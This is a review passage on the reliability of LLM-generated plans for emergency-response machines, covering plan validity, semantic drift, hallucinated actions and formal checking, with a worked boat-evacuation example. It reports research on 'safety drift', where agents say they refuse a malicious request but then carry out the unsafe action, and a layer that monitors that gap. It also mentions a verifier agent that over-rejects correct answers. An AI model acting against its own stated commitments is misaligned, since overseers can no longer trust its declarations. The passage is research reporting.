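# Reliability of plans written by language models in emergency response

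## How a language model's plan reaches a vehicle, a drone or a traffic signal

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from large collections of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. Since the early 2020s, researchers have used LLMs to plan what machines do. A person types what should happen, and the model writes the steps for a robot, a drone, a group of vehicles or a set of traffic lights. Emergency response is one intended use, because dispatchers have little time and give many of their orders in ordinary sentences.

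Several pieces of software stand between a written instruction and a moving machine. The planner, here usually an LLM, writes a plan, which is an ordered or partly ordered set of actions meant to reach a stated goal. Many systems add a formal specification, which states the goal or the rules in a language with exact meaning so other software can check them. The controller, at the end of the chain, is the software or machine that carries out the steps, such as a drone's autopilot, a signal controller or a dispatch system. Errors can enter at every handover, and a check at one handover usually misses errors that arose at another.

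### Plans for people to read

Early work did not connect the language model to a controller. Goecks and Waytowich (2023), in *DisasterResponseGPT*, put guidance from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency into an LLM's prompt and had it write disaster response plans. The user described the situation, the objectives and the available teams. The model returned three plans in prose, and the user picked one and refined it through typed comments. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard, all long since superseded, on one fictional scenario, an earthquake and landslide that cut off a small Californian city. They judged the results comparable to one human-written plan, but a single scenario and a single comparison plan are weak evidence for that.

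The plans in the transcripts left some details for the reader to work out. GPT-4's final plan assigned the "disaster response units with search and rescue dogs" both to clear the road and to search the destroyed houses. The scenario had two such units, so a reader would probably send one to each job. The plan also included a task to stabilise the hill, and an experienced officer would know whom to call about that. A controller can't act on either instruction, because it accepts only a fixed list of actions with their arguments, called its action vocabulary, and someone has to specify which unit goes where. Giving each action its inputs is called parameter binding. Grounding is the wider job of tying every word of a plan to an action, unit, place or value that exists in the system.

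### What makes a plan valid

Planning research is much older than LLMs and has exact terms for planning problems and plans. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues, 2025) defines a planning problem as a tuple (S, A, T, s_init, G). S is the set of possible states, each describing the whole situation at one moment. A is the set of actions, and T gives the state that results from running an action in a given state. The problem starts in s_init, and G is the set of states that count as success. A plan is a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, ..., aₙ₋₁ that leads from the initial state s₀ to a state sₙ in G, with sᵢ₊₁ = T(sᵢ, aᵢ) at every step. Planners rarely list T in full. Instead, notations such as PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language, from 1998) describe each action by its preconditions, which must be true before the action can run, and its effects,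 which are true afterwards.

Take a flood. A dispatcher types: "Send boats 1 and 2 at the same time to Mill Lane and the school, take everyone to the Hill Street shelter, keep off River Road." Nine people wait at the school and, let us say, four at Mill Lane. Each boat holds six, and both lie empty at a dock. The controller knows three actions:

- go(boat, place) needs a boat that is not already under way and a place on the system's list. Afterwards the boat is at that place.
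- load(boat, number) needs at least that many people waiting where the boat lies, and enough free seats. Afterwards they are aboard.
- unload(boat) needs someone aboard. Afterwards everyone who was aboard is ashore, wherever the boat happens to be.

The state here is the position of each boat, the number of people in it and the number of people at each place. The goal is that nobody remains at Mill Lane or the school and all thirteen people are at Hill Street.

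*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) gives the basic test of a valid plan. Every line must parse as a known action with proper arguments, each action's preconditions must hold in the state left by the earlier actions, and the goal must hold after the last action. There is no partial credit, so a plan with one bad line fails. A validator is a program that runs such checks before anything acts on the plan.

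Here is a plan for the flood, with boat 1 doing the A steps while boat 2 does the B steps.

| Step | Why its preconditions hold | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A1 go(boat 1, Mill Lane) | Boat 1 is idle at the dock | Boat 1 at Mill Lane |
| A2 load(boat 1, 4) | Four wait, six seats are free | Mill Lane empty, four aboard |
| A3 go(boat 1, Hill Street) | Boat 1 is idle | Boat 1 at Hill Street |
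| A4 unload(boat 1) | Four are aboard | Those four at the shelter |
| B1 go(boat 2, school) | Boat 2 is idle at the dock | Boat 2 at the school |
| B2 load(boat 2, 6) | Nine wait, six seats are free | Three left at the school |
| B3 go(boat 2, Hill Street) | Boat 2 is idle | Boat 2 at Hill Street |
| B4 unload(boat 2) | Six are aboard | Those six at the shelter |
| B5 go(boat 2, school) | Boat 2 is idle | Boat 2 at the school |
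| B6 load(boat 2, 3) | Three wait, six seats are free | School empty, three aboard |
| B7 go(boat 2, Hill Street) | Boat 2 is idle | Boat 2 at Hill Street |
| B8 unload(boat 2) | Three are aboard | All thirteen at the shelter |

All twelve lines parse, every precondition holds and the final state meets the goal. The two boats pick up different passengers, so it doesn't matter which boat is further through its list. But the order within each list does matter. For example, load(boat 2, 6) works as step B2 but would fail as step B6, because only three people are left by then.

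A valid plan can still be a poor one. After A4, boat 1 sits idle at the shelter while boat 2 goes back alone for the last three people, though a dispatcher would probably send boat 1. Aghzal and colleagues point out that even a correct plan from an LLM can be arbitrarily inefficient, and that research on LLM planners often overlooks this.

LLMs can fail the test on toy problems too. Debnath and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5-72B, a 2024 model from Alibaba, 40 small puzzles about stacking blocks, and it wrote a valid plan for 67.5% of them. When they replaced all the names of actions and facts with meaningless tokens but kept the logic the same, the rate fell to 40.0%. The model still answered every time, but it wrote more lines that did not parse or could not run. With 40 puzzles the uncertainty is large (95% intervals of 52 to 80% and 26 to 55%), and the model is old. Still, the result is a reason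 for some caution about the flood example, whose actions have ordinary English names. A dispatch system that labels its units and places with codes may be harder to plan for.

### Rules that the final state cannot show

The plan above passed, but the test did not cover two parts of the request, "at the same time" and "keep off River Road". Both concern what happens while the plan is carried out, and the goal describes only the final state. A plan that kept boat 2 at the dock until boat 1 had finished would reach the same final state and also pass. No step in this vocabulary can express the ban on River Road, because the action go specifies a destination but not a route.

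Temporal logic, a notation for rules about order and time, fills this gap. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (Ping, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM to translate a drone instruction into signal temporal logic, a version that covers measured quantities such as position. An optimiser then searches for a flight path that satisfies the formula within the drone's limits on speed and acceleration. No-fly zones become rules that must hold at every time step. For the boats, the ban on River Road would be written G[0,H](d ≥ 0), where G means "always", H is the last time step and d is the distance from the edge of the road, negative when the boat is on it. The logic also gives a margin, which for an "always" rule is the smallest value of d during the trip. A margin of 12 metres means that the boat never came closer than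 12 metres to the road.

If no path satisfies the formula, an LLM chooses which timing or task requirement to loosen, but the system never loosens the safety rules. Ping and colleagues tested this in simulation and in real flights. Putting safety first is sensible, but loosening a task requirement changes what the person asked for, so that person should probably be told.

"At the same time" is harder to translate into a formula than it looks. The formula could require that both A1 and B1 have begun within 60 seconds, but the request doesn't give that limit, so the person or model writing the formula has to make it up.

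Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control*, ask the LLM for a plan and temporal rules together, then compare the two. In their example, two trucks must drive to their destinations in parallel within 20 seconds and stay at least a metre apart, after which a robotic arm unloads them. The LLM's first plan scheduled the unloading in parallel with the driving. But the LLM had also written a rule that the arm may start on truck 1 only once truck 1 has arrived, and a checking program found the contradiction. The program marks each rule true, false or unknown based only on which events must precede which others, without simulating motion. The researchers prove that if the program marks a rule false, the plan breaks that rule under every timing that its order of events allows. The program usually marks a rule with a deadline unknown, because the order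 of events does not determine how long they take.

With the order corrected, the trucks' straight routes still crossed, and both trucks reached the crossing at the same moment. Checking the order of tasks could not have found this collision, but the tool that computes the trucks' motion reported it as a broken rule. The LLM then sent truck 2 on a detour of about 37 metres, too far for a truck that covers one metre per second and has 20 seconds. The next attempt worked. It gave each truck a 20-metre route and had them use the shared stretch at different times.

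The first check compares a plan with rules written by the same model, so if the model misreads the request in the same way twice, the plan and rules agree and the check finds nothing. Results from Dai and colleagues give a rough idea of how often this happens. They ran the August 2025 version of GPT-5 140 times across seven modelled scenes. The motion tool found a feasible execution in 128 runs (91.4%), while scripts and manual inspection confirmed that the original mission was met in 123 (87.9%). Five runs therefore satisfied their own formal rules but did not do what was requested. In the one disaster scene, an earthquake rescue with a crane, a robot dog, an ambulance, a drone and a bulldozer, the counts were 19 and 18 out of 20.

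### The last link: autopilots and signal controllers

The final handover to a single drone can be simple. *PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) turns the prompt "Take off to 5 meters then move forward 3 meters" into two calls, takeoff(5) and forward(3). A separate layer checks every motion command against an altitude band and a geofence (a boundary around the take-off point) before the command reaches the autopilot. If a command would cross the fence, the layer aborts it and the planner can replan. If the altitude is out of range, the layer changes it to the nearest limit, so the drone stays within the rules but flies at a height that nobody requested. *PEACE* covers 108 prompts tested in simulation and describes recurring failures rather than success rates.

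A geometric check of this kind does not take the mission into account. *AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026) therefore applies several checks to the drone programs that an LLM writes. Ordinary software checks the syntax and whether each call exists on the platform. A second LLM compares the program with the mission and can catch, for instance, a missing destination in a delivery program. The program then runs in a simulator, and another check examines the drone's path. The program's text does not reliably show whether the drone will clear every obstacle, and an invalid call may not show up in the path. In tests with OpenAI's o3-mini on five types of mission, with at most three rewrites, 44% of runs succeeded with the program checks alone, 56% with the path check alone and 88% with both.

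An LLM may have to write a plan before some of the facts it needs are available. *Physical Agentic AI* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a search mission in which a ground rover's destination becomes known only after a drone has finished searching. The system therefore treats the plan as a proposal, and a deterministic program checks each step just before it runs. The program first checks that the chosen robot has the required skill. It then checks that the arguments are valid, that the step is the next one due, that the robot's current state allows it, and that any value needed from an earlier step has arrived.

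For traffic signals, the LLM often outputs only a few numbers. In *Virtual Traffic Police* (Wei, Wang and Yang, 2026), the model receives the time, place and type of an incident and adjusts parameters of a conventional controller, such as how much traffic a lane can carry. The controller then computes the signal timing from those parameters and the measured queues. The researchers don't let the model control the lights directly because replacing existing systems is expensive, phase changes need decisions in less than a second, and a hallucinating model might give a green light to a blocked road.

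*SIGMA* (2026) makes a similar split for emergency vehicles. The LLM turns an instruction in words into a vector of ones and zeros, with one entry for each movement through the junction, where a one means priority. A controller trained by trial and error still picks the signal phase. If the language part fails, the vector is all zeros and the signals run on ordinary traffic data. This protects against a missing answer, but a well-formed vector that gives priority to the wrong movement would still reach the controller.

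### Three failures, three comparisons

Finding each kind of plan failure requires a different comparison. Comparing the plan with the request reveals semantic drift, a change of meaning between the two, such as a plan that sends the boats one after the other contrary to the request. Comparing the plan with what exists in the system reveals hallucinated actions, such as go(boat 3, school) when the dispatcher has no boat 3. Execution mismatch is a gap between a plan whose steps all exist and what the controller can or does carry out given the actual state, time and physical limits. For example, load(boat 2, 9) uses a real action and a real boat, and nine people are waiting, but the boat has only six seats.

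The three-part test of validity only roughly matches these failures. The first part detects hallucinated actions. The second detects a mismatch only if the recorded state is correct. If a fallen tree has blocked the route since the last update, the plan still passes the test, but the boat can't get through. The third part detects drift only to the extent that someone wrote down the goal correctly.

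A single step can also fail in more than one way. go(boat 3, school) is both a hallucinated action and drift, because the dispatcher named boats 1 and 2. If the system did list a boat 4 and a repair program swapped it in, the step would name a real boat but still not one the dispatcher asked for. The checking program of Liu and colleagues has a rule against this, called request containment, which forbids software from replacing a unit or destination the user named with a different registered one just to make the plan run. Repairing load(boat 2, 9) can cause a similar problem. If software trims the nine to six and nobody adds a second trip, every remaining step runs without an error, but three people are still at the school. This is a latent failure, an error that silently defeats the goal without stopping execution.

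## Semantic drift: when the plan no longer means what was asked

If the request is to evacuate nine people from a school, a plan that takes six and never goes back for the other three has drifted from it. Drift is easy to confuse with a vague request or a sensible change of plan, so the term needs a more exact definition.

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), a study of specifications for C programs, defines when a formal specification S is faithful to a requirement R. Beh(R) is the set of behaviours that R allows, and Beh(S) is the set that S allows. S is faithful when Beh(S) = Beh(R). It is too weak if it allows something that R forbids, too strong if it forbids something that R allows, and it can be both at once.

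The test for a plan is easier, because the plan only has to give one acceptable way of doing the job. The dispatcher in the flood would have been equally satisfied with boat 1 at the school and boat 2 at Mill Lane. A plan P has therefore drifted if Beh(P) contains any behaviour outside Beh(R), which means someone could follow the plan exactly and still break a condition of the request. This definition doesn't cover whether the controller can carry out the plan.

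### What does not count as drift

The definition assumes that the request has a settled meaning. "At the same time" could mean that the boats leave together or that they arrive together. A planner that picks one without requesting clarification is guessing, but its plan still fits a reasonable reading. Holding boat 2 at the dock until boat 1 has finished is drift because it fits neither reading. Some requests have no recoverable meaning. The test data for *LTLGuard* (2026), a system that translates requirements into temporal logic, include the sentence "a must always hold, but if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover". No translation of this sentence can be faithful, and a planner that receives such an order can only request clarification.

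Goal drift is a different problem from semantic drift. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a temporary subgoal that comes to dominate the overall goal while an agent is working. In one of the paper's examples, an agent's first search identified the actress it needed to answer a question, but the agent then spent three more searches on the same film. In another, several agents shared the work, and the one that checked answers kept rejecting good ones because its role was to admit only answers beyond doubt. In the flood example, a planner with goal drift would keep looking up road closures after it had found a safe route, while both boats waited, though its plan may still mean exactly what the dispatcher asked.

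The remedy also differs. Shen and colleagues trained a second model to monitor the agent and intervene, which raised scores on seven question-answering benchmarks by 6.66 points, while the same model without that training raised them by 1.84. Because such a supervisor monitors the work as it unfolds, it might not detect that the goal was wrong from the start.

A deliberate change of plan is not drift either, if the person who made the request is told about it. If no safe route lets both boats travel together, the planner can report this and the dispatcher can drop the condition, which changes the request itself. Making the same change without reporting it is drift. For example, an LLM tested by Dai and colleagues reacted to collision warnings by running two trucks one after the other, although the request was to run them in parallel. A repair program that swaps in a real but wrong destination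 also causes drift.

The literature has no standard terms for semantic drift. *LLM-based Robot Task Planning with Exceptional Handling for General Purpose Service Robots* (2024) uses "faithfulness hallucinations" for output that departs from the user's instructions and "factuality hallucinations" for errors such as a call to a "find" action that the robot doesn't have. But its example of a faithfulness hallucination, an answer to "Give me a cola", looks like a formatting error, and the system responds with a reminder about the format. Reported rates of unfaithful plans may therefore measure quite different things in different papers.

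### How the flood request loses its conditions

Several small omissions are usually enough to cause drift. For example, a dispatcher's order might pass through a summary, a task list, a formal goal and, after a setback, a new plan, losing one condition at each step.

| Stage | What it contains | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Send boats 1 and 2 at the same time to Mill Lane and the school, take everyone to the Hill Street shelter, keep off River Road | Nothing |
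| Summary | Boats 1 and 2 to take everyone from Mill Lane and the school to Hill Street, avoiding River Road | "At the same time" |
| Task list | Boat 1: one run from Mill Lane to Hill Street. Boat 2: one run from the school to Hill Street. Both: avoid River Road | "Everyone", since nine people wait at the school and a boat has six seats |
| Formal goal | At least ten people at Hill Street | "Keep off River Road" |
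| New plan | Boat 2 makes both runs | The second boat |

None of these steps looks careless by itself. A summary is supposed to be shorter than the original. Whoever wrote the task list may not have known how many seats a boat has. The formal goal adds up one run from each place, four people and six, and leaves out the route, as the original goal did.

Because "at the same time" was dropped, boat 2 is still at the dock when a fallen tree forces boat 1 to turn back. The planner now receives the formal goal and the failure report, but not the dispatcher's words. It writes eight steps for boat 2: go(boat 2, school), load(boat 2, 6), go(boat 2, Hill Street), unload(boat 2), go(boat 2, Mill Lane), load(boat 2, 4), go(boat 2, Hill Street), unload(boat 2). In this example, the route from Hill Street to Mill Lane runs along River Road.

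A validator accepts this plan because all eight lines parse, every precondition holds, and ten people are at the Hill Street shelter at the end. The original set of goal states, G, included only states with all thirteen people at the shelter, but the new set, G′, includes every state with at least ten there. The plan's final state is therefore in G′ but not in G. The validator checks the final state only against G′ and doesn't receive the request as input, so even a more careful validator would accept the plan. Restoring G would reveal the three people at the school, but not the trip along River Road or the idle boat.

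Drift towards a stricter goal is often easier to notice than drift towards a weaker one, because a goal that is too weak still produces a plan and nobody complains. If the formal goal had required everyone to be at Hill Street within five minutes, the planner would have found no plan and somebody would have asked why.

Program verification can miss the same kind of error. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) works partly with Dafny, a language in which a programmer writes a contract for each piece of code and a tool proves that the code meets it. In one test, the requirement is a method that removes the front element of a list, but the contract describes removing the last one. The proof succeeds because the code meets the contract. The Dafny test set contains 182 mismatches between requirement and contract, chosen so that all of them pass verification.

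### How often translation goes wrong

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest early measurement, using a benchmark of 145,918 pairs of text and PDDL. The model is given a description of a task and the domain file, which lists the available actions, and must write the problem file, which states the objects, the initial state and the goal. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, wrote files that a parser could read in 96.1% of cases and that a planner could solve in 94.4%, but the files matched the task described in only 24.8%.

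To get the last figure, Zuo and colleagues had to test whether two PDDL files describe the same problem, since one problem can be written in many ways. Their program turns each file into a graph with a node for every object and every fact. It then adds facts the goal leaves out but that must be true in any goal state the planner can reach. For instance, if every ball has a place in some room, the robot's grippers must be empty. Finally, it looks for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the two graphs identical. Zuo and colleagues prove that, when the identity of each object matters, such a matching exists exactly when the files state equivalent problems.

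Drift explains only part of the gap between 94.4% and 24.8%. The models often added object types to two domains that do not use them, apparently from habit, and accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored the types. A file with these added types may state the right goal in a form that the supplied domain doesn't accept. The tests also used only toy domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Even with these limits, the results show that solvability is very weak evidence that a file means what was asked.

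Newer models do much better on a narrower task. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, gave six models from 2025 a domain file, a list of objects and a goal in plain language, and asked for only the PDDL goal. Employees of the researchers' company wrote the 90 goals, and most came from people with no experience of PDDL. The models translated 92% to 96% of the goals correctly, and only one answer had invalid syntax. These models did not have to write the initial state, so the comparison with *Planetarium* is loose, but it suggests that a figure from 2024 no longer describes what current models can do.

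Half of the 90 goals could not be expressed in the given domain, and the correct response was to say so. "Keep off River Road" would be such a goal in a system whose "go" action does not specify a route. Each model still wrote a PDDL goal for two to four of the 45 impossible requests. Balyo and colleagues report that an earlier prompt produced many more such answers, which they reduced by listing reasons why a goal might be inexpressible. A dispatch system could easily do the same, and should explicitly allow the planner to answer that the notation cannot express a condition.

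Rules about order and time seem to be harder. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) translates sentences into linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of steps. Of its outputs, 93.7% were well formed, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference formula. The system also checks that a formula can be satisfied and isn't trivially true, and 86.2% of outputs passed every check, so at least two in three of the formulas that passed were wrong. The general-purpose models in the comparison did worse (GPT-4o reached 14.7% with five worked examples in the prompt), but all of them are old.

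Forcing a model to write grammatical formulas improves their form much more than their meaning. In *LTLGuard*, a combination of grammar constraints, retrieved examples and logical checks raised the share of valid formulas written by Mistral-7B, a small model, from 10.0% to 92.8%, while the share with the right meaning rose from 7.1% to 38.5%. This may be worse for a dispatcher than it sounds, because the system stops at a malformed formula but accepts a well-formed one with the wrong meaning.

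Better benchmarks for PDDL exist now, though they measure different parts of the problem. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) introduces about 460,000 pairs of text and PDDL, the ones a planner could solve out of about 1.7 million. Fixed templates generated the text from the PDDL, so the sentences follow the structure of the notation, unlike a dispatcher's order. *PDDLCoder* (2026) makes the task harder by withholding most of the domain, so the model has to work out preconditions and effects itself. It tests whether the resulting plans run in the target environment. That is a useful test of execution, but a plan can run without doing what was asked.

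### Replanning: drift or adaptation?

In the flood example, the plan lost its second boat when the planner reacted to a setback. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) offers some evidence on how replanning changes a plan. It tested agents on 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding a shop's opening hours. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano wrote a plan, either in ordinary language or as PDDL-style actions, and tried to carry it out. If a step failed, the model could revise the plan once. The same model then compared the original and revised plans with subgoals based on human experts' annotations.

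| Human subgoals, % | Ordinary language, before | After | PDDL, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect match | 60.6 | 56.1 | 67.7 | 59.0 |
| Split into several steps | 29.5 | 33.8 | 22.7 | 19.6 |
| Partly covered | 5.7 | 6.1 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| Missing | 4.2 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 14.5 |

Perfect matches fell in both formats, yet the agents completed more of their subgoals after replanning and succeeded at more tasks. A plan can fall short of a perfect match without drifting from the request. For example, splitting "add the highest rated activity to your wish list" into selecting the activity and then adding it changes nothing that the user asked for. Only the last two rows of the table are likely to contain drift. One partly covered subgoal specified Audi cars made between 1992 and 2015, but the model's plan filtered for years before 2015, which would include cars from the 1980s and exclude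 those from 2015.

For plans in ordinary language, the last two rows add up to 9.9% before replanning and 10.1% after. Most of the lost perfect matches became split steps. For PDDL plans, the same sum rose from 9.6% to 21.4%, almost entirely because of missing steps. That looks more like drift, but it could also result from how the plans were compared. The model was prompted to list only the remaining steps if it kept the old plan. If the comparison used only the new list, steps that the agent had already completed would count as missing.

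The rise in subgoal completion is only weak evidence for the opposite view, that the changes were useful, because the agent rewrites its subgoals when it replans and may have made them easier. Overall success also rose, and it is a better measure because the judge compares the result with the original instruction. The judge was again GPT-5 nano, which agreed with the researchers on 43 of the 50 final results they checked by hand. On balance, the study seems to show adaptation for plans in ordinary language and leaves the question open for PDDL. It also shows that such questions can be settled by comparing the new plan with the original request, condition by condition, rather than with the old plan.

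A model can also state a condition correctly and then act against it. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, ran several LLMs as tool-using agents over many turns, on ethical dilemmas, malicious requests and harmless controls. They found cases of what they call safety drift, in which a model's declared intention to stay safe weakened over the conversation. A model might say it refuses a request, then start gathering information for it and finally carry out the unsafe action. The researchers measure the gap between what a model declares and what it does, and blame agent software that keeps the model's reasoning separate from the record of its actions.

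Safety drift is a gap between a model's words and its own later actions, so it differs slightly from semantic drift. It still matters to dispatchers, who might well come to treat a planner's acknowledgement as assurance. If a planner replies "Understood, both boats will keep off River Road", the reply shows only that the model received the condition, not that step 40 will respect it. Yu and colleagues propose a software layer that compares each action with the declared intention. When they replayed recorded failures through it, the layer could intercept the violations they had observed, with no false alarms on the harmless tasks, although a replay can't show what the agent would have tried next.

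### Detecting drift before anyone acts on the plan

One check is to translate the formal version back into words and compare it with the request. In the flood example, the translation would say "at least ten people at Hill Street" where the request said "take everyone to the Hill Street shelter", and most readers would notice the difference. Amster and colleagues found that the choice of translator matters, because one that has read the original requirement tends to include it in the translation even when the formal text does not. In their tool, one model translates the formal text into English without access to the requirement, and another compares the two English texts.

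The tool was tested on 3,234 pairs in four formal languages, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 translating and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging. The score is the average of the percentage of faithful pairs accepted and the percentage of faulty pairs flagged. The tool scored between 87.9 and 93.1 across the four languages. A single call that showed Sonnet both texts scored 79.6 to 84.0, and the same call with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors scored 83.0 to 88.9.

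Most of the gain over that better-informed call came from fewer false alarms. On Lean, a language for mathematical proofs, the tool flagged 88.4% of the faulty pairs, while the call flagged 95.9%. An average that counts false alarms and missed errors equally may be the wrong score for an emergency, where a missed error is probably worse than an unnecessary question. In a further test, the judge also saw the formal text, and the tool's advantage disappeared with the strongest judge.

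The method of comparison also matters. "Boats must not use River Road" and "Boats must use River Road" differ by one word, so a check based on similar wording would score them as a close match. The test pairs of Amster and colleagues include 763 negated theorems and 92 in which "for all" became "there exists", which is roughly how "everyone" turns into "someone". *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) warns that translating back is not always a reliable sign of a correct translation, and instead checks that every clause of the request has a counterpart in the formal text and that every clause of the formal text has one in the request. If a long order loses one short clause in translation, the two texts still look similar as a whole, but this check finds that the clause has no counterpart.

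Logic offers a stricter comparison, but only between formal texts. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) gives the usual definition for temporal logic: two formulas are equivalent if exactly the same sequences of states satisfy them. Software can check this and will detect a dropped "not". But the test needs a correct formula to compare with, and nobody has one for an order a dispatcher has just given. The two formulas must also use the same names for the same things. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) uses an LLM as judge instead, partly because a faithful translation may use different names.

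Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, check translations into logic without needing a correct formula for comparison. An LLM translates a rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again. A solver searches for a situation in which the two formulas give different results. If there is none, they are equivalent. The researchers tested this method with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. As an independent check, they used another model that estimates whether one text follows from another, and so can label a change as strengthened, weakened or contradictory. With repairs in place, rules that failed the solver's test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift on this measure as rules that passed.

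Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that their test can miss an error when both formulas have the same wrong meaning. The flood goal shows how easily this happens. The formula for "at least ten people at Hill Street" translates into those same English words, which translate back into the same formula, so the two pass the solver's equivalence check. The error occurred before the first formula was written, and only a comparison with the dispatcher's words would find it.

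Another option is to ask for several translations and check whether they agree. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, suggests having software search for a case that satisfies one translation but not the other. The dispatcher can then be asked about that case, for example whether boat 2 may leave ten minutes after boat 1. Agreement doesn't prove that the translations are correct, because models can share an error that more samples would not expose. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), LLMs translated most requirements almost perfectly, but for one of them several models wrote an "if-then" in the wrong direction. If the rule "if the siren sounds, the boats stop" were reversed to "if the boats stop, the siren sounds", a boat that sailed on through the siren would no longer break it.

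These checks fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), which deals with formal versions of mathematical statements, combines an LLM's direct inspection, a back-translation, a numerical check, and a check for statements that are true only because nothing meets their conditions. Any serious mismatch blocks automatic acceptance. A version of the numerical check should work for dispatch. Software could test a few concrete outcomes against the formal goal, such as ten people at the shelter and three at the school, and show the dispatcher which of them count as success. The dispatcher wouldn't need to know the notation, but the check would cover only the outcomes that somebody thought to include.

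Only the person who made the request knows what it meant, and asking them helps a good deal. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites an accuracy of 86.11% for translation into temporal logic when the user can resolve ambiguities, and 44.4% when the user cannot. Even with the user's help, about one translation in seven was wrong. A system can ask only about doubts it detects, so it will not ask about a condition it has dropped without noticing. It also matters which text the person sees and when. A dispatcher who approved the summary in the flood example would have approved a version without "at the same time". Approval given before the tree stopped boat 1 would not cover the plan the system wrote afterwards.

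## Hallucinated actions: what counts as one and how the risk is estimated

If the flood planner writes the step airlift(school), the controller cannot carry it out because its vocabulary contains only go, load and unload. Looking up the action in that vocabulary catches the error. Other bad steps are harder to classify, and researchers disagree about which of them to call hallucinations.

### Four kinds of bad step

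| Step | What is wrong with it | Hallucinated in the narrow sense? |
|---|---|---|
| airlift(school) | The controller has no such action | Yes |
| go(boat 2, Mill Lane Hospital) | The action exists, but the place does not | Yes |
| go(boat 1, dock), after boat 1 has landed its passengers | Everything exists, but nobody asked for the trip | No |
| load(boat 2, 9) | Everything exists, but the boat has only six seats | No |

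In the narrow sense, a step is hallucinated only if it names an action, unit, place or value that does not exist. Software can check most names against a list, without knowing the water level or what the dispatcher wanted. The trip to the dock passes this check because boat 1 and the dock both exist. It is a surplus step, and it becomes semantic drift only if it breaks a condition of the request, for example by using River Road. Loading nine people into boat 2 is an execution mismatch.

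Invented values are the hardest to detect. If a planner fills in a water depth of 1.2 metres for a street that nobody has measured, the number is plausible and has the right format. There is no list of valid depths to check the number against, so the system would have to record where each value came from. A format check alone is weak evidence. *HALLPERM* (Alam, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, some of them from 2026, and found risky undocumented arguments in under 1% of cases, so nearly every call would pass such a check whether or not it made sense.

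### A definition based on time

Cybersecurity researchers have proposed a much wider definition. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, use an LLM to plan the recovery of a computer network after an attack. The LLM writes actions as free text, such as an instruction to disconnect an infected server, so there is no fixed vocabulary to look them up in. The researchers therefore define a hallucinated action by its effect. Action aₜ is hallucinated if

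E[Tₜ₊₁ | a₀, ..., aₜ] ≥ E[Tₜ | a₀, ..., aₜ₋₁].

Here Tₜ is the time still needed to finish the task at stage t, assuming the best possible choices from then on, and E is the expected value. An action is hallucinated if it doesn't reduce the expected time still needed. The paper's examples include patching a vulnerability that doesn't exist and shutting down a component that has nothing to do with the attack.

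The two definitions can give different results. Suppose both boats in the flood are empty at the shelter and three people are still waiting at the school. Four steps would finish the job: go, load, go, unload. If the planner writes go(boat 1, dock), four steps still remain, so the step is hallucinated under the time-based definition but not under the narrow one. The narrow definition seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "hallucinated" here, because the step wastes a trip but contains nothing made up.

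Precautions are a more serious problem for the time-based definition. Suppose the controller also had an action for handing out life jackets, which takes five minutes. This would make the passengers safer but would not reduce the distance the boats still had to travel. The time-based definition would therefore count this sensible precaution as a hallucination, although the narrow definition would not.

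An engine check, by contrast, can lengthen the rescue without counting as hallucinated, because the formula ignores how long the action itself takes. Suppose the rest of the rescue takes 40 minutes, with a 5% chance of a breakdown that would add an hour. The expected time left is therefore 43 minutes. A ten-minute check removes that risk and lowers the expected time left to 40 minutes, so it is not hallucinated, even though the whole rescue now takes 50 minutes.

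So whether a precaution counts as progress depends on how the goal is written. The security planners define recovery by six conditions: the attack must be contained and assessed, the evidence preserved, the attacker evicted, the system hardened and its services restored. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, an earlier paper by Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu for the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), gives an example in which preserving evidence takes 120 of the 151 minutes of a recovery. That step counts as progress only because the goal includes it. Putting on life jackets would also count if the flood goal included "every passenger wears a life jacket".

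The NDSS paper defines a hallucinated action slightly differently, as one that leaves the expected recovery time unchanged. Read literally, this excludes actions that increase it, such as shutting down an unrelated server. The later definition includes them because it uses "≥". Hallucination rates from different papers, even by the same researchers, may therefore not be comparable.

### When the scene and the task disagree

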